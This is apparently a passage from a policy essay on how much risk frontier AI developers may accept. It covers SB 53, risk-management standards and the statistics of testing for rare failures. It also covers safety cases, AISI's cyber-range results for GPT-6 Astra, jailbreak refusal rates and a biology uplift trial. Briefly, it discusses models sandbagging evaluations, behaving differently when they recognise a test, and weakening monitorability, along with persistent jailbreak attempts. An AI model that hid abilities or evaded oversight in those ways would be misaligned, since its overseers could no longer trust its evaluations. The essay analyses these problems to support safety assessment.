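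California can resist this by deciding how much detail it expects. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), counts the level of detail among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. The study describes a dilemma for governments, which may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early and leave society exposed to serious dangers if they wait. SB 53 addresses this dilemma by relying on companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the companies' claims.

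The dilemma applies to the frameworks too. A rule that prescribed particular tests in 2025 could by now require tests that every model passes. A stated risk tolerance would go out of date more slowly, and the state could ask for the reasoning behind it as well as the figure.

Critics consider verification the weaker half of the approach. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Singer and colleagues are more hopeful but accept that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. They regard SB 53 as a first step that should produce evidence for later laws.

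An outside reviewer could check whether a company ran the tests it promised, and perhaps whether it ran them well. But the reviewer could not judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable without a defined risk limit.

The study may influence how the state resolves these questions. One of its writers, Michael Chen, has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' summaries. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has moved to Anthropic, which the law regulates.

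### Other states, Washington and China

Singer and colleagues report that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. CSIS identifies New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315 as part of an emerging consensus that developers should publish and follow safety frameworks. As under SB 53, the government requires a policy and the company decides how much risk the policy allows. The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, and it was still considering its own approach when the Carnegie study appeared in November 2026.

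China has set numerical pass marks for public generative AI services, mainly covering banned content, discrimination and similar harms. Under technical requirements that a national standards committee issued in 2024, at least 90% of a sample of a model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions that it ought to refuse. Officials can set a number for these harms because a tester can read a thousand answers and count the bad ones, but nobody can count catastrophes this way.

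### Technical standards

Organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop international standards by consensus. These standards describe in some detail how to manage risk, but they do not specify how much risk a company should tolerate.

| Standard | Written for | What it asks about acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
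| ISO 31000 | Any organisation and any kind of risk | Decide how much risk to take, and of what kind, in light of the organisation's objectives |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | People who write safety standards | Aim for tolerable risk, which depends on the current values of society |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Organisations that develop or use AI | Apply the approach of ISO 31000 to AI |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Managing AI across an organisation | Set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks |
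| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Organisations that develop or use AI | Set a tolerance, and stop if the risk is unacceptable |

ISO 31000 and Guide 51 differ in whose view of risk counts. A company can reasonably set its own tolerance for a bad investment, because its owners bear most of the loss. But if its model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims will have no connection with the company. Guide 51 suits that case better because it refers to what society accepts, but it doesn't explain how a company should find out what that is.

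AI risk management standards were also designed for the AI systems that came before general-purpose models, as Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*. They suit a system with one defined use, such as assessing loan applications, better than a frontier model. ISO reviews its standards only every five years.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary framework in January 2023 and added a supplement on generative AI in 2024. The framework explicitly does not prescribe a risk tolerance. It advises organisations to stop developing and deploying a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks sufficiently. Like the companies' own policies, it gives no numerical threshold for "sufficiently".

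Ziosi and colleagues compared the standards with the safety frameworks of five leading developers. The frameworks name specific dangers and sometimes provide for outside stress tests, which standards rarely do, but they often lack the justification for risk criteria that the standards expect. The researchers recommend that future standards for frontier AI require developers to give reasons for their thresholds, explain how they handled uncertainty, and tie each threshold to the severity and likelihood of harm. They also want risk levels to be comparable, so that a "high" risk of cyberattack is about as bad as a "high" risk from biological weapons. These requirements would not limit how much risk developers can accept, but they would expose a company that accepts 100 times more risk in one area than in another.

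European standards bodies are preparing standards to support the AI Act, but their work on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, has drawn the most attention. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for those systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, depending on whether the standards were ready. Lawfare notes that the proposal does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. The Act lets companies rely on the Code for those models until a European standard exists.

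## How much evidence does a numerical tolerance demand?

Suppose a regulator allowed a model to give dangerous help in at most 1 in 10,000 conversations. The most direct way to check this is to run test conversations and count the failures. The number of tests needed grows quickly as the limit gets stricter.

### The rule of three

If a model fails each test with probability p, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. After n passes, testers conventionally treat a value of p as implausible if it would make that result less than 5% likely, so the largest plausible p solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so np must be about 3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

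*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, uses the rule to plan its experiments. Supporting a claim that an agent causes damage in under 1% of runs takes a few hundred clean runs. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the exact formula, 1 − δ^(1/n), where δ is the accepted chance of error and n is the number of clean tests. Showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes about 45 clean tests. Higher confidence requires more tests. At 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, give 4,602 clean tests as enough to support a limit of 1 in 1,000 at that level.

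A single failure raises the bound by more than half. The chance of seeing at most one failure in n tests is about e^(−np) × (1 + np), which falls to 5% when np is about 4.7, so the bound becomes about 4.7/n.

| Limit on the failure rate | Tests needed if none fails | Tests needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |
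| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

A developer that planned 30,000 tests and saw one failure might run another 17,000 and pass the model if none of those failed. But a model whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the first round and a further 2.6% chance of passing after the extension, so the extension raises the chance of error from 5% to 7.6%. *CORE-RL* recommends adding tests only while a pass still looks possible. This saves effort, but the developer has to set the rules for extra rounds in advance and allow for them in the calculation.

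### From thousands of tests to millions of uses

A failure that occurs once in a million uses has a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests. If people use the model 100 million times a day, the failure occurs about 100 times a day.

To show that the failure occurs less than once a day on average, the developer would need a bound of 1 in 100 million. That requires 300 million tests without a failure, equal to three days of real use. In general, showing that a model fails less than once in a given period takes three periods' worth of failure-free tests. For a limit of one failure a year, that means three years' worth of use, or about 110 billion tests.

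Judging a model's answers can be harder than generating them. If 10,000 copies of a model each answered one question a second, they would answer 3 billion questions in three and a half days. But if an automated judge misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If it also wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, someone has to check 300,000 false alarms. Long tasks also take a lot of computing time. Testing an agent on 30,000 eight-hour tasks would take 27 years with one copy, though the developer could divide the tasks among many.

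### What the calculation assumes

The rule of three holds only if the tests are independent, resemble real use, and are run on the same system that people will use. All three assumptions are questionable for frontier AI.

Attackers undermine the second. Suppose one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards. An ordinary user has a one-in-a-million chance of typing such a prompt, but an attacker searches for one and may then publish it, giving everyone who copies it a good chance of success. The failure rate measured in ordinary conversations can therefore be far lower than the rate for attackers.

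Model updates and repairs both break the assumption that the system is unchanged. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. When an AI developer retrains a model to remove one fault, it changes parameters that also affect the model's other answers, so strictly the count of failure-free tests restarts from zero.

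Repeated attempts violate the assumption of independence. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models without using tricks to bypass their safeguards. They took each model's most likely answer to each request, then sampled 10,000 answers to each.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
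|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These are small models, and the leading ones may refuse more reliably. But the experiment shows that one answer per request reveals little about how reliably a model refuses. If a request works once in 10,000 tries on average, a user who runs it 10,000 times with a script has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

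Repeating questions can also make a test look bigger than it is. A developer that asks 300 questions 100 times each has run 30,000 tests, but it may have learned little more about other questions than if it had asked each one once. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that, for agents that get many attempts at a multi-step task, statistical guarantees depend on assumptions that audits do not test, and that changing those assumptions can substantially change how many attempts count as safe.

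### The case against testing alone

Software engineers ran into these limits in the early 1990s, when computers were taking over the controls of aircraft and trains. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer with no prior knowledge should believe about software that has run for some time without failing. Under their assumptions, the observer should give it an even chance of running for the same length of time again. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Establishing an even chance of lasting a billion hours would take a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

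Prior beliefs do not help much unless they are very strong. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. The observer can reach that conclusion only by more or less believing it before the test.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't close the gap either. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose engineers corrected each fault as it appeared. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the expected wait for the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and each remaining fault takes longer to find and matters less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

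Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a flight control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of over 1.1 million years to see a single failure with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. Short chatbot answers come close to this exception, but long autonomous tasks do not.

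Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours did not cover software faults, according to Littlewood and Strigini, because the industry had no method that could demonstrate such a low rate for software. The certification guidelines prescribed good development practice instead. *Design for Validation* reports that British regulators certified the Airbus A320, which depends on computers to fly, although their head of avionics admitted that they could not fully verify its software. AI researchers who cite the one-in-a-billion figure are therefore citing a standard that aviation did not apply to software, the part of the aircraft most like an AI model.

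More modest claims are still possible. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This is compatible with Littlewood and Strigini's argument, which concerns extreme reliability. Testing can show that a system meets a limit of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 if the assumptions hold.

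### Prior knowledge and better tests

One reply is that nobody judges a system from its test results alone. Engineers trust a new bridge partly because they understand the design and have built similar ones. Littlewood and Strigini accept this but doubt that such evidence can add much confidence in software. If a company's method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer whose first ten models were all safe could therefore claim about a 92% chance that the eleventh will be safe. Even that assumes the eleventh resembles the others, which a more capable model may not.

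A developer can also look for tests that better distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures a test by how far its result should move a reviewer's beliefs. Suppose a reviewer is unsure whether a model gives harmful answers once in 100 prompts or once in 200. If 520 prompts, the size of a popular benchmark, produce no harmful answers, the odds of the worse rate fall to about a fourteenth of what they were. If the rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result cuts the odds by less than a quarter. When the worse rate is below about 1 in 70,000 and the other is half that, even 100,000 prompts without a harmful answer would not halve the odds.

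The calculation changes if skilled attackers do the testing. Kaur imagines a team that breaks unsafe models 90% of the time and safe ones 10% of the time. A single failed attempt by this team cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were, which is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts in the harder comparison above. But if the team also breaks 85% of safe models, its failure cuts the odds only to two thirds. To judge how reassuring a red team's failure is, the developer therefore needs to know how often the team breaks acceptably safe models as well as unsafe ones. Kaur's rates are illustrative, since few teams have measured their own.

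### Layered safeguards

If a model refuses all but 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests, and a separate filter blocks all but 1 in 1,000 of the answers that remain, one request in a million gets through both. The developer could check each safeguard with 3,000 tests without a failure, instead of the 3 million needed to test the combined system directly.

That multiplication works only if the two safeguards fail independently. If a tenth of the requests that get past the model also get past the filter, one request in 10,000 gets through, 100 times as many as if the failures were independent. A shared weakness is quite likely, because a request in code or an obscure language may get past both. Software engineers had the same problem when separate teams wrote several versions of a program so that the correct versions could outvote a faulty one. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and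 Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, and the researchers rejected independence with 99% confidence. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this happens partly because some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

The developer can try to measure the overlap by collecting requests that get past the model and running them through the filter. If the filter blocks all of 300 such requests, the rule of three bounds its failure rate on them at 1%, and the combined failure rate at 1 in 100,000. But the model lets through only 1 request in 1,000, so collecting 300 takes about 300,000 ordinary requests, as many as a direct test of both safeguards would need. Red teamers could produce the 300 much faster, though their requests may not resemble those of real attackers.

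Layered safeguards help more when they work in different ways. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot carer, whose safeguards may fail together if they share a language model. A safeguard that relies on a separate model of the robot's movement makes the chance of a joint failure easier to estimate.

At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, a different kind of safety layer helped lower the reliability required of the software. The designers wanted software that would fail to shut down the reactor at most once in 10,000 demands. Bishop and colleagues recount that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system without software could justify a stronger claim. Later tests on representative inputs supported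 the 1 in 1,000 figure.

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that systems should be designed so that they do not depend on complex software being extremely reliable. This is easier for the operator of a power station or a hospital than for the developer of a general-purpose model, who has little control over the systems around it.

### Forecasting rare failures from smaller samples

A count of failures doesn't distinguish a model that nearly failed from one that never came close. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how close each query comes to causing a failure by estimating the probability, however small, that the model gives a harmful answer. They then examine how the highest probabilities rise as the number of queries grows.

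In an invented example, the most dangerous query in 100 succeeds once in 10,000 tries (10^−4), and the most dangerous in 1,000 succeeds once in 100 (10^−2). A tenfold increase in queries halves the exponent, from −4 to −2. If the pattern continues, the most dangerous query in 10,000 will succeed once in 10 tries, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about once in 3. In that case, a developer who has tested only 1,000 queries can expect a serious weakness at 100,000.

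The actual method transforms each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

The tests used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the method used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all sample sizes tested, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes little computation but misses other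 wordings. A smaller test sampled whole answers. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any query would produce a harmful answer more than half the time.

A developer with a limit of 1 in 10,000 would need a forecast below 1 in 100,000 to allow for a tenfold underestimate, and some forecasts would be too low by more than that. The study extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, to hundreds of thousands of queries rather than billions. It also assumed that later queries would resemble the test queries and that attackers would not adapt.

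Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that a forecast can underestimate risk when the test set lacks a rare kind of query. They applied the method to real user prompts labelled "toxic" and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tried. A better formula cannot fix this if a model's behaviour on common prompts carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones.

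Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model to make its worst results easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly use a small set of inputs to forecast the worst results in a large set, and adjust the model to reduce the error. They block any change that would make the forecast more accurate by making the model riskier. In a game where a language model had to protect a password, this cut the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60. In a simple simulated maze with traps, it cut the error by a factor of 14. The idea is promising, but a developer would still have to include the rare kinds of input in the training set, and may fail to imagine the most worrying ones.

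Angell and colleagues make rare failures easier to observe by altering a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They sample from this version and correct for the difference. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each such answer counts as a hundredth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also used these estimates to forecast the average and worst results on new queries.

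In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the original model instead of creating an unsafe version. They have it start many answers, use its internal activity to judge which are heading towards harm, and devote more of their samples to those.

These methods reduce the resources needed for testing, which is valuable when the limit is 1 in 10,000 and each test requires a lot of them. They help less with choosing which queries to test. Methods that extrapolate also need checks on whether the data fit the assumed pattern. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns that estimates of how quickly extreme results become rarer are prone to false positives, and finds that earlier work on language models did not run a full set of such checks.

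### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even with excellent test results, a safety case rests on an argument that could be mistaken. Bishop and colleagues worked out how this doubt affects the failure probability an expert can safely claim. In their example, the expert is confident that a system's failure probability is below y, but assigns probability x to being wrong.

In the worst case consistent with these beliefs, the system always fails if the expert is wrong, which has probability x, and fails with probability y, the highest value the expert's claim allows, if the expert is right. The overall chance of failure is y(1 − x) + x, or x + y − xy.

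If the expert is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, then x is 0.01 and y is 0.001. The bound is 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001, or about 0.011. The expert can claim a failure probability no lower than about 1 in 90, and nearly all of that comes from the 1% doubt. Improving the system tenfold, so that y is 0.0001, would lower the bound only to about 0.0101, while halving the doubt would lower it to about 0.006.

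To claim a figure of 1 in 1,000 this way, the expert would need to be 99.91% confident that the true figure was below 1 in 10,000. For a limit of one in ten million, the expert's doubt about the whole argument would have to be smaller than one in ten million, and no one can seriously claim that much confidence in an argument about frontier AI.

The bound is deliberately pessimistic, since a system that always fails would be easy to spot. Bishop and colleagues show how quickly clean tests lower it. An expert who starts out 99% confident in a failure rate below 0.0005 can claim nothing lower than 0.0105 before testing, 0.00057 after 50 clean tests, and almost exactly 0.0005 after 1,000. More clean tests can never take the claim below 0.0005 unless the expert adds a further judgment, such as some probability that a simple program has no faults at all. An expert could hardly make that judgment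 about a language model that chooses its words partly at random and has at least a tiny chance of producing a very wide range of answers.

A more serious limitation for frontier AI is that fifty clean tests help only if they could have exposed the problem the expert was worried about. If the 1% doubt is that attackers will find a trick the testers missed, or that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind will not reduce it.

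### Stating confidence in a safety case

Bishop and colleagues recall a proposal from British nuclear safety discussions to add to the ALARP duty on risk a duty to be "as confident as reasonably practicable". When their paper was written, regulators had not made this a formal requirement. Like ALARP, it could work without a figure for the total doubt, since a developer can often see an easy way to remove a particular doubt.

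Barrett and colleagues tried to measure confidence in an AI safety case with a method called Assurance 2.0. The assessor checks that the argument is logically sound, gives each of its basic claims a probability, and then combines these into a figure for the whole argument. They applied the method to part of a safety case on cyberattacks, which claims that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days.

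For illustration, they gave the three supporting claims probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, and added some doubt about the reasoning that connects the claims to each other and to the evidence. Multiplying all the probabilities gave a confidence of about 20%. A more cautious method, which subtracts the total doubt from 100%, gave zero. The two methods nearly agree when every doubt is small, but with doubts this large, the result depends as much on the method as on the evidence.

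Barrett and colleagues propose estimating the probabilities with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasons and revise their answers. Their version uses language models in place of human experts, so outsiders can rerun the process and read the reasoning. That makes the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily more accurate, because models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. The researchers think the approach deserves further investigation.

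Barrett and colleagues' other advice depends less on exact numbers. They want some people, including some from outside the company, to have the explicit job of finding flaws in the safety case. The developer would then rank the resulting doubts by how likely each is to be right, how much it would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve. They found the process useful, even though the numbers were hard to justify. They also recommended standard guidelines for assessing confidence in frontier AI.

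Such methods don't work for some doubts. The cyberattack case relies on monitoring after release because nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that don't yet exist. An assessor who doubts the monitoring is supposed to estimate the risk that it misses an attack, but has little to base the estimate on when the attack is unknown. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers may have to argue instead that society could withstand the attacks they fail to foresee.

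## What can evaluations show about a model?

Evaluations measure how a model performs on a set of tasks, and a developer has to argue from that performance to a claim about safety. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI wrote out one such argument in full in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). The template shows how a developer could argue that a model isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. At the time, developers mostly relied on such inability arguments, often without spelling them out.

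### An argument that a model cannot help attackers

Goemans and colleagues left numbers out of the template's top-level claim because they thought tying test results to a numerical limit would suggest more rigour than anyone could deliver. They divide attacks into novel and conventional. For novel attacks, the developer relies on monitoring after release and a plan to take the model offline. That could fail if the harm comes faster than the developer can react, or if the developer is reluctant to withdraw a profitable product.

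For conventional attacks, the argument runs from a risk scenario to a claim about the model:

| Step | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scenario | The model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure | The developer misses a scenario, perhaps because governments keep the method of attack secret |
| Proxy task | Hacking puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text, or "flag" | The puzzles differ from real attacks, or the developer picks ones its model does badly |
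| Test result | The model scores no higher than an apprentice in cybersecurity | Evaluators make mistakes or don't draw out the model's full ability |
| Claim | The model cannot raise a non-expert to an apprentice's level | Attackers have better tools or data than the evaluators had |

The template needs only the "easiest" scenarios, which require the least sophisticated abilities. If a model can't help with these, it probably can't help with harder ones. This assumes that the same tasks are hard for models and people, which isn't always true. A model might get stuck on a login page that any office worker could manage, yet find a flaw in source code that would take an expert weeks to find.

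Interpreting the score in the third row also requires a baseline of how real apprentices do on the same puzzles. Goemans and colleagues would ideally measure this by experiment, but study volunteers may not try as hard as criminals who expect to be paid.

### Why failure is weaker evidence than success

If a model breaks into a test network, the evaluation shows that it can do so under those conditions. Failure doesn't prove that the model is incapable, because it may have had a bad prompt, too little time or no suitable tools.

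In a hypothetical example, a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A capable model would fail the test 40% of the time, and an incapable one would pass by luck 1% of the time. A pass raises the reviewer's estimate to 98%, but a failure lowers it only to 29%. Repeating the test won't help much if every run lacks a tool the model needs.

Elicitation is evaluators' effort to draw out a model's best performance. They can refine the prompts, add tools such as a web browser, build software that lets the model work through a long task, or train the model further on examples of the task (fine-tuning). How hard they should try depends on the attacker they are considering. Goemans and colleagues think limited effort may be enough for amateurs. For the most skilled attackers, evaluators should ideally stop only when no known method would predictably produce a large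 improvement.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which Booz Allen, a consultancy, asked 18 models to break into a live network. At first only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished, but a cheap harness (software that organises a model's work) closed the gap. Based on the first round alone, someone could have made an inability argument for the other 17 models, and it would have been wrong for any that needed only the harness to finish. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk".

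Even thorough elicitation shows only what evaluators can get a model to do today. Attackers may keep improvements in elicitation methods secret, and a government may have a private collection of software flaws that would make better training data than the evaluators have. Goemans and colleagues suggest leaving a safety margin for such improvements when setting the capability threshold.

A model might also fail an evaluation on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that models at the time could do this. Fine-tuning offers some protection, because training a model on successful examples may bring out an ability it was hiding. Fine-tuning can still miss the ability if the examples are poor or if the model would have solved the task in a way the evaluators didn't anticipate.

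### When models stop failing

An inability argument needs a test that the model fails, and such tests are becoming harder to find. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, whose hacking abilities led to the pause in August, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of those abilities. A better model could not score higher, so the benchmark can no longer show how capable the best models are or how quickly they are improving.

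Newer questions can restore some of that information. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months. The score may be lower partly because the model had seen older flaws described in its training data. But an attacker who used the model to try five such flaws, with an independent 39% chance of success on each, would still have a 92% chance of exploiting at least one.

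A stronger result came from AISI in December 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models have completed the hardest one. The network, called Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it contains no deliberate weakness for a model to find. The models had to take control of the company's research systems without a password or any human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

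| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on this network, which is enough to show that it succeeds often, though 12 runs would be far too few to show that a failure is rare. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time.

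The run times also show how easily a test with a time limit can miss an ability. If AISI had stopped each run after 24 hours, at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 completed runs would have counted as failures. With a five-hour limit, neither model would have completed a run, because the fastest, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

AISI's conditions made the attack easier in several ways, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists:

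- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security team to notice an attack and respond.
- One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach protected systems from outside without first breaking into the machines in between.

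The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most real company networks. But AISI thinks the models could have done better with a bigger budget, better software or a human guide.

The experiment shows that these models can defeat a carefully secured network when nobody is defending it. It is less clear how they would do against an alert security team. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all of the company's simulated network attacks but in only 52% of its evasion tasks, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's result, because the two organisations used different targets, but a safety case based on Irregular's result alone would have been much more reassuring.

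### Falling back on safeguards

Once a developer can no longer argue that a model is incapable, the safety case has to rest on safeguards or the model's good behaviour. OpenAI reached that point with Astra in August, when it could not rule out that the model had "Critical" hacking abilities.

AISI had switched off Astra's safeguards, so its result doesn't measure them. OpenAI tests the safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past them. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

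This is a big improvement, but a persistent attacker can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting useful help, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, that chance would be over 99%. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter rules to users it considers risky, so the refusal rate alone doesn't determine how many attacks succeed.

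Testers' failure to break a model's safeguards is inconclusive, just as a model's failure on an inability test is. A successful jailbreak proves that the safeguards have a vulnerability, but if nobody finds one, the safeguards may be strong or the testers may have lacked imagination. OpenAI rechecks Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, which can confirm that old vulnerabilities remain fixed but not that there are no new ones.

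Monitoring, another common safeguard, is also becoming less dependable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for AISI that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

### Benchmarks and uplift studies

Misuse requires a person as well as a model, but a benchmark tests only the model. An uplift study is an experiment that compares people's success at a task with and without a model's help. It can show whether people get good advice from the model and act on it, but it is slower and more expensive than a benchmark.

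The difference matters most in biology. The best models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory procedures and troubleshooting, but making a virus also requires physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured how much models help novices in a real laboratory.

The trial lasted eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group, with 76 people, could use the internet but not AI. The other group, with 77, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together represented the process of making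 a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and had to work out which materials to request.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The small difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. With only nine successes in total, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the main outcome ranges from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as it had.

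Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. Participants with AI finished the cell culture task about six days sooner on average, and they had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had registered in advance.

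Whether the trial is reassuring depends on the risk tolerance. At the top of the confidence interval for the main outcome, AI would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, a gain of roughly 11 percentage points. That is well below the 25-point limit that Raman and colleagues proposed, so the trial is fairly good evidence that these models stay within the limit for these people. But in the invented example of deriving a capability threshold, the company could allow a rise of only 0.1 points, and this trial is far too small to show that the rise is that low.

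The null result is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026. In 2025, the models often gave participants the wrong genetic sequences and materials, so people who used AI made their first requests sooner but were no more likely to request the right things. Newer models may no longer make those mistakes, and users may have become better at asking for help.

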